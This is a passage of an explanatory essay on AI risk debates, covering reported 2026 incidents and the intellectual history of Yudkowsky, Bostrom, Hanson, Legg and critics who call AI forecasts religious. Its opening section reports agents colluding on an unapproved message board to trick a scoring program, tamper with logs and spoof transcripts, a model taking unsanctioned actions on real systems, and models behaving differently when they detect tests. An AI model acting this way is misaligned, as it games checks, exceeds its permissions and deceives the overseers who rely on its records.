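The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 gave both camps something to study. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, used a message board that nobody had approved. Over several days, groups of these agents worked on tricking a scoring program into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

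This looks a lot like instrumental convergence, since nobody asked for secrecy or break-ins, and both were useful for getting a high score. But the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, a much narrower goal than ruling anyone. At least one agent refused to join in because it considered the activity malicious. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. This is more awkward for optimists who hope to control AI by reading its records, because they need to be able to trust those records.

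The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, so OpenAI's agents were not unusual. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a British government test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and turned off its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so this rate does not show how often such actions would happen in everyday use.

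Anthropic also searched about 481 million of its own transcripts for unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases and no others of similar severity. In all four, the model had been told that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. That makes the behaviour look more like a mistake than a rebellion. But an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four cases, and Claude did part of the reviewing in the larger search. In September Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for the next Mythos model.

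Good behaviour in tests is also becoming harder to interpret, because newer models recognise tests more often. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems were already adjusting their behaviour to what they believed an evaluator was looking for. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect what it did, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic says little about how this changes the model's behaviour, so a good result could come partly from the model behaving better when it thinks it is being checked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its safety case the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes. Erasing a system's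 memory after every test, as Belrose and Pope suggest, doesn't help if the system can recognise a test while taking it.

None of this evidence comes from a system that could win a fight with humanity. METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers, but probably couldn't fully automate AI research. The r in the formula for resisting shutdown is still low. The 2026 incidents make it harder to believe that AI will stay within its instructions by default, but we can't tell from them how a system would behave if it expected to get away with anything.

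A person can find AI's power both exciting and frightening. Clark (2025), who co-founded Anthropic, is optimistic about the technology, but in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* he regards AI systems' awareness of their situation as a symptom of something complex that people can "neither fully explain or predict".

### Whose control?

If the engineers solved all of this, the water system in the first example would reliably do what it is told. It would obey even if the mayor ordered it to cut off a district that voted against her.

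In the formulas, this is a failure of G, and greater control makes it more likely. With P at 0.9 and G at 0.8, raising C from 0.3 to 0.9 cuts the chance of losing control from 63% to 9%, but triples the chance that people keep control and use AI badly, from about 5% to 16%. Most people would accept that trade, but someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is almost as bad as extinction should be less enthusiastic.

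Some of the people most confident that AI can be controlled worry most about who will control it. Pope expects controllable AI to let governments, companies and rich individuals directly buy intelligence that obeys them. He thinks a repressive state could already use AI about as capable as GPT-4 to search nearly everyone's messages for dissent. Andreessen ridicules the idea that AI could want to kill people, but he considers Chinese dominance of AI a real and frightening risk.

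Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, argues that if at most five companies each run up to three of their best AIs, with a million copies of each, about ten minds could end up making almost every important decision. If those AIs are docile, he adds, the people who instruct them would have more power than any government has ever had.

A developer could train the water system to refuse the mayor. But the system could then also refuse an engineer who is trying to correct a real fault, and it may mistake one for the other. One compromise is to let it decline to take part in something harmful but never resist being corrected or switched off. The system would then leave the district's water running, and the mayor would have to send someone to close the valve by hand, who might also refuse. But the compromise protects nobody if the mayor can retrain the system until it agrees, so it also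 matters who is allowed to retrain it.

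## Singularity advocates who became AI risk advocates

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found an institute to build superintelligence as fast as possible. He saw little need to control it because he expected any superintelligent machine to be good. He later dropped that belief but still expected such a machine to be overwhelmingly powerful, and he now wants the whole world to stop trying to build one.

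That change alone is enough to turn hope into fear. In the earlier formula, B is the chance that an AI nobody controls is benevolent. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI will become overwhelmingly powerful and thinks nobody will be able to control it. They would give abundance a 90% chance if B is 1, and catastrophe a 90% chance if B is 0. Between 1996 and 2002, Yudkowsky moved most of the way from the first position to the second.

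### The extropian mailing list

Yudkowsky developed his ideas among the extropians, an online community that hoped to use technology to escape ageing, death and other human limits. Nick Bostrom and Eric Drexler were also members. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) explains that the name plays on "entropy", the tendency towards decay. A personal web page, *Extropianism*, describes the movement as a response to the "doomsayers" of the 1960s and 1970s, who thought that population would outgrow the food supply, but some of its members later became the best-known doomsayers about AI.

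In his 1998 post *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky recalled borrowing a book by Vernor Vinge from the library. Vinge wrote that once people created intelligences greater than their own, the world would "pass beyond our understanding". Yudkowsky thought Vinge was right and decided at once that this would be his life's work.

A few months later, aged 17, he published an essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. He started from the observation that computing speeds double every two years, and considered what would happen once AI systems did the research. After two years of work, they would be twice as fast. If chip factories sped up as much as the researchers did, the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

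Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay to the extropians list on 18 November, saying that it included an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Within weeks, somebody on the list objected that intelligence might level off at some universal point. Yudkowsky replied with a definition of smartness based on what a mind finds obvious, can invent and can comprehend, but a definition can't show that intelligence has no ceiling.

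### A plan to finish by 2010

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published two documents for people who shared this aim. One of them, *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), redefined the word "singularitarian". It had meant someone who thought technological progress would cause a singularity, and Yudkowsky changed it to mean someone who works to bring one about.

The other document, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), explained how. Programmers would write a "seed AI", less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly. The target date was 2010, or preferably 2005. Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he thought a nanotechnology war might otherwise destroy humanity first. He shared that fear with Bill Joy, but he rejected relinquishment for much the same reason as Kurzweil, that a ban would leave the work to terrorists and rogue states. If governments regulated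 AI, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He also wanted "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley" to fund the project.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, started in July 2000 with money from a donor named Brian Atkins.

Yudkowsky also had a humane reason for haste. About 150,000 people die every day, and he hoped superintelligence would end this while his four grandparents were still alive. At that rate, about 55 million people, or 0.9% of the world's population in 2000, would die during a one-year delay. If superintelligence is certain to be good, delay has no benefit that offsets those deaths. But if it might kill everyone, a one-year delay saves lives on average if it lowers that risk by at least about one percentage point. The argument for haste therefore depended on his belief that superintelligence would be good.

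He did consider that superintelligence might exterminate humanity, himself included, an outcome he called the "Shiva-Singularity". He wrote that this "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

### Why he expected superintelligence to be good

In a series of autobiographical posts in 2008, Yudkowsky explained why he had once believed that superintelligence would imply "supermorality". The belief began as an intuition, he recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral*. He had used his intelligence to work out his own moral code, and nobody could explain a problem of cooperation to a chimpanzee.

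By 1997 he had an argument, which Yudkowsky reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Either some actions are really right, or none are.
2. If none are, no choice is better than any other, so people can ignore this possibility when they decide what to do.
3. If some are, humans have failed to work out which ones in 2,500 years of philosophy, so they need a superintelligence to find out.
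4. The superintelligence will then do what is right.
5. So building it is the right thing to do, if anything is.

The argument seemed to rebut any warning in advance. If someone warned that the machine would wipe out humanity, then either that was the right thing for it to do, or nothing was right and there was no basis for objecting.

The fourth step assumes that any mind that works out what is right will want to do it. But a tax lawyer can understand exactly what a law is meant to achieve and use that understanding to help clients get round it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalizes this objection.

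The second step also fails. Let m be the chance that some actions are really right. Let R be the advantage of building the machine if they are, and L its advantage, judged by what people want, if they aren't. The overall advantage is

m × R + (1 − m) × L

Yudkowsky had set L at zero, but people can want to stay alive even if there are no moral facts. If the machine would kill them in that case, L is a very large negative number, and building the machine looks wise only if m is close to 1 or R is enormous.

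### Three years of second thoughts

Yudkowsky noticed the problem with the second step in 2000. He writes in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that he was thinking about Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would probably prefer not to die even if life were meaningless. It seemed wrong to take Atkins's money for a project that ignored that preference. So Yudkowsky began to work out how programmers could give a machine a morality in case it didn't find one for itself, a subject he called Friendly AI.

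In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky says that in 2001 he still regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan and still meant to start programming as soon as the institute could afford it. He had given up the assumption that AI couldn't be dangerous, but then repeated his old arguments against regulating it.

Yudkowsky's writings from 2001 support this. In the April revision of the *Principles*, he called it "probably true" that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, but he no longer knew whether this meant it would be kind. In June he published the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He wrote that AI might quickly improve "enormously past the human level", so a safe design couldn't depend on the AI being stupid or misinformed. Success and failure would both have "arbitrarily large" consequences. The table of contents marks regulation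 and relinquishment with minus signs and support for selected projects with a plus.

Yudkowsky was also fairly hopeful that a good design existed. A sceptic might imagine an AI that is asked to solve a famous mathematical problem and turns the whole Solar System into computers to do it. Yudkowsky answered that everyone who hears this story recognises the AI as unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements might make them too. Quintin Pope later made a similar argument about language models. The same objection applies to both arguments: the AI would have to care about these judgements as well as understand them.

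The last step came in 2002 from a science-fiction story that Yudkowsky was trying to write, involving a physical device that forced a particular outcome to happen without thinking about it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he describes comparing this device with natural selection and human intelligence. All three narrow the future to a small range of possibilities, and he decided that this was the part of intelligence that mattered. A machine that did it well would steer towards whatever outcome its design specified, without needing to discover what was right.

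Yudkowsky then concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as "computers without programs to run". The design was supposed to gather the means first and discover the purpose later, but it would never have found one. In late 2002, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he decided to stop until he knew what he was doing.

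Yudkowsky wrote these posts about six years after the events, and he admitted that he couldn't bear to reread his old work and wasn't sure of the order of events. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Yudkowsky realised only in 2003 that making AI friendly would be hard. Documents from the time confirm the direction and rough dates of the change in his views, but his own account is the only evidence for his reasons.

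### What he kept

| Year | How powerful would AI be? | Would it be good? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Beyond human comprehension | Yes | Build it as fast as possible |
| 2000 | Able to end death and suffering, or humanity | Probably | Build it by 2010 |
| 2001 | Far beyond the human level, perhaps quickly | Perhaps not without careful design | Build it, with a design for friendliness |
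| 2008 | Far beyond the human level | Not unless somebody solves a very hard problem | Solve that problem first |
| 2025 | Far beyond the human level | No, if people use anything like present methods | Stop everyone from building it |

Yudkowsky's belief in the power of intelligence changed very little. In 2008 he wrote that he still saw intelligence as "the lever that lifts worlds", though he no longer felt sure that a superintelligence could travel faster than light. The same year, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, he wrote that there was no special reason for AI to climb the scale of intelligence and stop "exactly on the human dot".

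The institute also kept its belief in AI's transformative power as its aim changed. In 2000, it aimed to start an intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens with Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and says the institute aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from one.

The word "singularitarian" has come to cover both hope and worry about the singularity. The futurist David Wood has the word on his business card, according to Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*. He also warns that the singularity is likely to be "profoundly bad" if people don't pay attention.

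In his posts, Yudkowsky critiques his earlier belief in the machine's goodness in detail, but he doesn't examine his belief in its power as closely. Newport similarly complains, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, that Yudkowsky went straight to the dangers of superintelligence in a later interview without explaining how anyone would build it. One interview is weak evidence that he has no explanation, and he has written at length about how machines might improve themselves. But once he had found a serious error in one belief he adopted at 16 or 17, he had good reason to check the others. In late 2008, a friend from inside the movement did some of that checking.

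### Hanson's business plan

Robin Hanson, an economist who shared a blog with Yudkowsky, also expected machines to transform the world. He had pointed out that the world economy took about a thousand years to double under farming and now takes about 15. Another jump of that size could make it double every few weeks. Hanson thus accepted much of the power premise, but he doubted that one project could race ahead of everyone else.

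Hanson's opening example in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is a company called UberTool that asks a venture capitalist for money. It has found a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until it is ready to burst out and more or less take over the world. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. In the past, the gains from such tools have usually run out or spread to other firms. In the 1960s, for example, Douglas Engelbart's team deliberately built computer tools to make itself better at building computer tools. The team produced the mouse and much else, but it did not take over the world.

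Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is unlike other tools. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but humans can do things that chimpanzees can't do at all, such as travel to the Moon. He also compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died away when each splitting atom set off, on average, slightly less than one more, but at 1.0006 it kept growing until the physicists stopped it. This number corresponds to r in Good's argument. Neither the long history of disappointing AI nor the reactor comparison shows whether r will ever rise above 1.

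Events since then have partly supported both of them. Several large companies lead AI development and none has left the others far behind, which is closer to Hanson's picture. But he expected AI to need a vast stock of separately built knowledge and skills, and one general method of learning has supplied much of both. An AI that improves itself might still put one company far ahead.

Their disagreement affects how people might lose control of AI. If Hanson is right, no single machine will be able to overpower everyone, and people could rely on laws, trade and rival machines for protection, though they could still lose control gradually.

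### Bostrom feared because he hoped

Bostrom made no such reversal. According to Ough, he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to promote the improvement of human bodies and minds. By 2001 he was writing about existential risks. He worried about extinction partly because he thought humanity had so much to lose, and one of his concerns was that nanotechnology or machine intelligence might prevent humanity from reaching a transhuman future.

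He set out the reasoning in a 2003 paper called "Astronomical Waste". He cited an estimate that for every century people put off settling the local supercluster of galaxies, about 10^46 potential human lives are lost. That sounds like an argument for extreme haste, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. If a good future would last T years, a delay of d years loses only the fraction d / T of it, whereas extinction loses all of it. A delay is therefore worth accepting when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than

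d / T

If the future lasts a billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to 10 million years. Unlike Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day, which counts people who exist, Bostrom's sum counts mostly people who might exist one day. A reader who cares only about the living can therefore reject Bostrom's sum. But by the earlier calculation, that reader should also accept a year's delay to lower the risk by about one percentage point.

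In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with part of a donation from the computer entrepreneur James Martin. Its early work was largely about the ethics of enhancing people, and it turned more towards AI in the early 2010s. Bostrom was writing a general book on catastrophic risks when the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). The book opens with an unfinished fable about sparrows who go looking for an owl's egg so that they can raise a strong helper. Only one or two of them think they should first learn to tame an owl. In 2024 the institute closed and Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, about how people might live once technology had solved their practical problems.

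### Two who weren't converted

Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build general AI, called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in many years. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (Goertzel, 2008), he considered how to stop an AI that rewrites its own code from drifting away from its original goals, and admitted that he hadn't found the answer. He worked for a time as the Singularity Institute's director of research.

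In October 2010 Goertzel published a post called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The idea was that anyone who built advanced AI without a proof of its friendliness would very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that this could happen but said nobody had given a rigorous argument that it was likely. He argued that although a mind picked at random from all possible minds might well be indifferent to people, AI developers would not be picking at random. He expected researchers to learn more about machine ethics from building and observing early systems than from theory.

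Goertzel's point about random minds is a good one, and it shifts the dispute to how precisely developers can choose a system's goals. Training picks one of many possible systems that score well, and pessimists think many of those would have goals nobody chose. Studying real systems, as Goertzel proposed, is now standard in safety research. It works as long as the systems are too weak to do serious harm while people study them.

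Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains out of evolving neural networks, agreed with the pessimists about the danger of advanced AI but still wanted to build it. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted "artilects", machines trillions of times more capable than people. He thought humanity would split between Cosmists, who wanted to build them, and Terrans, who opposed it, and that the two sides would fight a war that could kill billions. He sympathised with both but sided with the Cosmists because he thought creating godlike beings was worth the risk to humanity. Yudkowsky had briefly entertained that position in his remarks about the Shiva-Singularity but later abandoned it.

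Goertzel and de Garis had ample opportunity to hear the warnings. Both accepted that AI would be enormously powerful and kept working on it, Goertzel because he expected it to go well and de Garis because he was willing to accept a bad outcome.

### Legg's case for getting there first

Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel's company, Webmind, before he took a doctorate in machine intelligence. With his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, he collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and proposed a mathematical one:

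intelligence = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is an agent's average score in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. An agent counts as intelligent if it scores well in many environments, with simpler ones given more weight. The definition doesn't require the score to measure anything good, so Legg had no reason to expect a highly intelligent machine to be moral.

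He commented on Yudkowsky's September 2008 post, questioning the plan to solve friendliness first and build AI afterwards. He thought solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who waited would be too late to affect the outcome. Most AI researchers he talked to thought worrying about safety was "nuts". If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He advised making the first powerful AI as safe as possible.

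Suppose a careful project has a chance w of finishing first and a chance s of producing a safe machine if it does. If a careless rival wins, the chance of safety is t. The overall chance of a good result is

w × s + (1 − w) × t

In an invented example, a machine built by any other project has a 1% chance of being safe. If the careful project hurries, it has a 50% chance of finishing first and its machine has a 10% chance of being safe, so the overall chance of a safe machine is 5.5%. If it waits until it understands more, its machine's chance of being safe rises to 50%, but its chance of finishing first falls to 5%, so the overall chance is about 3.5%. On these numbers, Legg is right to hurry. But if hurried work gives the careful project's machine only a 2% chance of being safe, hurrying lowers the overall chance to 1.5%, and waiting is better.

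Yudkowsky thought s was close to zero for anyone who hurried. He replied that the problem was a "sheer blank wall", and that being better than the competition didn't count for anything. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, said there was no point in arriving sooner without knowing the plan led somewhere good. The formula also treats the rivals' speed as fixed, but a strong new competitor may make them hurry too.

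Two years later, Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He continued to worry about the danger, and in a 2011 interview he called AI his number one risk for the century.

### Did the warnings recruit builders?

DeepMind's founders needed an investor who would take them seriously. In 2010 Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference, which the investor Peter Thiel supported. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. Google bought the company in 2014.

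That purchase helped bring about OpenAI. Elon Musk and Sam Altman had both praised *Superintelligence*, and Ough reports that Musk made the first major donation to technical work on AI safety. In May 2015, three months after publishing his own warning about superhuman machine intelligence, Altman emailed Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google got there first. They announced OpenAI that December.

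In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI, and that he might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Altman was teasing an opponent who wanted OpenAI to stop, and he had an interest in making the best-known critic of AI look like its founding father. But he was well placed to know why he helped to start OpenAI, and his emails and essays from 2015 fit what he said.

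Without the Singularity Institute, DeepMind might have started later or smaller, and AI might have reached its present state a few years later, though nobody can estimate this with any confidence. Legg and Hassabis already wanted to build general AI when they met Thiel, so the movement gave them money but not their ambition. The breakthroughs in neural networks around 2012 came from Geoffrey Hinton and others who had no connection with the extropians, and large companies would have pursued them anyway.

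Hopeful texts also recruited people, as the warnings did. Legg has said that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the same book that had alarmed Joy, persuaded him around 2001 that powerful AI was coming. The programmer George Hotz, who founded a company that makes driver-assistance systems, included *Staring into the Singularity* in a 2023 list of five links that shaped how he thinks. Both cases are evidence that the power premise attracts builders even when it isn't presented as a warning.

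OpenAI is the best example of warnings about AI leading people to build it. But a handful of founders can't show whether warnings attract more builders than they put off, because people who read Bostrom and chose another career don't appear in histories of AI companies. A fair test would compare the careers of similar students who had and hadn't read the warnings, and nobody seems to have done one.

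Research on AI risk has helped AI developers more directly. Ough notes that Paul Christiano and Jan Leike both spent time at the Future of Humanity Institute before helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety researchers wanted to use it to make AI do what people intend. It also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and every major language model now relies on it.

Altman's email suggests that a warning about AI is most likely to lead readers to start an AI company when they also believe that somebody will build AI regardless, and that they themselves would do it more safely than whoever is ahead. Without those beliefs, the danger is a reason to stay away. Yudkowsky now argues against the first belief by calling for an international ban. In 2000 he used much the same reasoning to justify spreading the idea of the singularity, arguing that if singularitarians didn't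 do it, someone else would.

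## The reading of both forecasts as religious prophecy

Between 1996 and 2002, Yudkowsky went from expecting machines to save humanity to fearing they would destroy it, and kept most of his other beliefs. To some critics, this looks like switching denominations within one religion. They think that believers in abundance are waiting for heaven and believers in doom for judgement day, and that both groups have borrowed a much older religious story.

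A critic who calls the forecasts religious may be making any of three claims:

- Form: the forecasts resemble religious prophecy.
- Descent: they came from religion, or from movements like it.
- Falsity: they are therefore wrong.

Critics have good evidence that both forecasts resemble religious prophecy in form, and some evidence that they descend from it. But only the claim that the forecasts are false would give anyone a reason to stop fearing AI or to stop hoping for much from it.

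### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compares popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. The authors of those texts expected God to defeat evil soon and to establish a perfect new kingdom. Because sin had tainted human beings, they would need new, angelic bodies to live in it. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, list four matching beliefs in the books about AI:

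1. The world is divided in two, with mind and machine on one side and body and biology on the other.
2. People are unhappy in the world as it is, because they learn slowly and then die.
3. A glorious new world of computation will replace it.
4. People will enter that world by uploading their minds into machines.

Moravec even describes a resurrection, in which future computers simulate dead people so accurately that the copies are as good as the originals.

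The order of events matches too. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys the old world and creates the New Jerusalem. In the AI version, technology first produces a paradise on Earth, and then machines replace biological life. The same story therefore contains both abundance and the end of humanity as we know it. Moravec and Kurzweil welcome the ending because they count uploaded minds as people, but Joy doubted that uploaded minds would still be human.

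The doom forecast resembles religious prophecy less than the utopian one does. In Revelation, a just God rewards the faithful. In Yudkowsky and Soares's warning, nobody is saved, and the superintelligence kills people because it has a use for their resources, not because it has judged them.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, tries to fit doom into a six-stage pattern: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. But the promise of utopia comes mostly from optimists and the threat mostly from pessimists, so many people in the debate believe only part of the sequence. Thelot's secular example is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second, yet an asteroid warning could follow most of this pattern and still be correct. Thelot concludes from the similarities that warnings about AI "are of less concern in the making of policy".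 That conclusion would follow only if apocalyptic warnings were always false.

Geraci is more careful. He does write that these hopes for AI result from widespread Judaeo-Christian beliefs about the apocalypse, but he thinks their religious background matters "whether or not they are plausible". Part of his evidence is a contrast with Japan. In Shinto, spiritual power can live in trees, rocks and manufactured things, and Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots. A Japanese engineer he quotes says that people there see a machine as "a friend or partner".

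This suggests that religion influences what people want from machines. It is weaker evidence that religion caused the forecasts, since Japan and the United States differ in many other ways. People almost everywhere fear death, so anyone who describes a technology that might end death will probably sound religious, whether or not religious writing influenced them.

### Lanier's charge of dogma and Kurzweil's reply

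Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made the charge from inside the computer industry. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he attacked six interlocking beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". Roughly, the first five are that information is the best way to understand reality, that people are only patterns of information, that inner experience is unreal or unimportant, that Darwin's theory explains all creativity, and that faster chips will bring better software. The sixth is that computers will become the ultra-intelligent masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020. Lanier called this a belief in "an eschatological cataclysm in our lifetimes" (eschatology is the theology of the end of the world). He applied this description to both Joy's fears and Kurzweil's hopes.

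Lanier's objection to the sixth belief was practical and didn't depend on the label. He argued that hardware was improving exponentially but software wasn't, and he asked readers to judge this objection separately from his views on the other five beliefs. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken an hour to index its files. His new one was far faster but took all night, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read it. A small error could also stop a large program completely. If hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, he expected "a planet of helpdesks", and he joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the robots.

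Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that he saw the coming changes as "neither utopian nor dystopian" and didn't think any particular future was inevitable. On the point about software, he noted that $5,000 bought a speech-recognition program with a 1,000-word vocabulary in 1985, and that by 2001, $50 bought one with a 100,000-word vocabulary. He estimated that programmers' productivity was doubling every six years, which was much slower than the growth in chip power but still exponential. He also argued that complex software needn't be brittle, because neural networks organise themselves and can do things their designers never programmed.

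Kurzweil was right about neural networks. Lanier had objected that people had given no evidence that they could write software intelligent enough to design its own successors. Developers have since avoided much of that difficulty by training networks instead of writing out every rule. But today's AI draws much less on the detailed study of the brain than Kurzweil hoped. Both men were partly wrong about engineering, and calling the belief a dogma would not have helped anyone predict which parts they would get wrong.

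### A schism and a family tree

The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, compares the AI camps to a religion that the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon proposed two centuries ago. Its followers were to worship progress, with Isaac Newton as their chief saint and a 21-member "Council of Newton" directing science, but they split into feuding sects. Farrell sees the accelerationists as a sect that worships progress and the doomers as a sect terrified of godlike machines, and he traces both to Vinge's 1993 essay. He calls Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* a "Nicene creed" because it uses the words "we believe" 113 times. SSRC's *beginning the intelligence age* (2026) also describes the manifesto's tone as creedal. But political manifestos often list beliefs, and listing them like a creed doesn't make the beliefs true or false.

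Vinge quoted Good, and Turing and Butler had predicted the rise of the machines even earlier, so Vinge's essay can't be the only source. But Farrell's main complaint is that the quarrel draws attention away from practical questions. At the British government's AI summit in 2023, he writes, extinction and AI's promise took up the main event, and other subjects went to a sideshow called the "AI Fringe". That complaint is fair if both sects are wrong, but if the doomers are right, extinction deserved the attention.

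People in the dispute use the comparison to attack their opponents. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" after someone threw a firebomb at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026. AI safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, overwhelmingly condemned the attack.

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks both camps belong to one faith. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, named it TESCREAL, after seven movements:

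- Transhumanism aims to overcome the limits of the human body and mind with technology.
- Extropianism was its optimistic branch in the 1990s.
- Singularitarianism works towards the singularity.
- Cosmism looks forward to people merging with technology and spreading through space.
- Rationalism is the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve human reasoning.
- Effective altruism uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
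- Longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future.

Gebru and Torres argue in a 2024 paper that these movements share an ancestry in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling heredity. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a first wave of eugenicists, following the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, tried to control who had children. A second wave, from the 1990s, hoped that genetic engineering could improve people within a single generation. Transhumanism, a term popularised in 1957 by the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley, links the two. Gebru and Torres think the old prejudices survive, for example in a preoccupation with IQ. They call AI utopia and AI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", since the same people expect AI to solve every problem if it is aligned and to bring doom if it isn't. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* also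 quotes an article in which Torres writes that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

The history of the extropians shows that many of the personal links are real. But this account leaves out people such as Hinton and Bengio, who spent decades working on neural networks before they began to warn about them. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who wants to build AGI holds these views, but argue that the views still drive the race to build it.

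In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist movement, concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share several unusual assumptions, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But people can hold one of the seven TESCREAL beliefs without the others, and many who worry about AI reject transhumanism.

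Brennan later told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to be "transformative the same way the internet was", whereas many safety advocates expect machines that could kill everyone or make everyone immortal. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier list of shared assumptions, and with Oldenburg and Papyshev's view that Andreessen celebrates self-improving machines. If Brennan's description is right, Andreessen doesn't hold the power premise, and the two sects share less doctrine than Farrell and Torres suppose.

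Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should and shouldn't be used for. This objection doesn't depend on any intellectual link to Galton.

### Does a suspect origin make a belief false?

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is usually called the genetic fallacy. This reasoning fails in Galton's own case, because he also developed the statistical idea of correlation, partly to study heredity, and scientists who reject eugenics use correlation every day.

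Whether the world will end can be an ordinary scientific question. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski begins his talk *Superintelligence* (2016) with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb test could set the atmosphere on fire. Fusing two nitrogen nuclei releases energy, so the danger depended on whether the reaction would sustain itself. A fire that consumes the whole Earth is as biblical as any fear about AI, but the physicists could calculate that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it.

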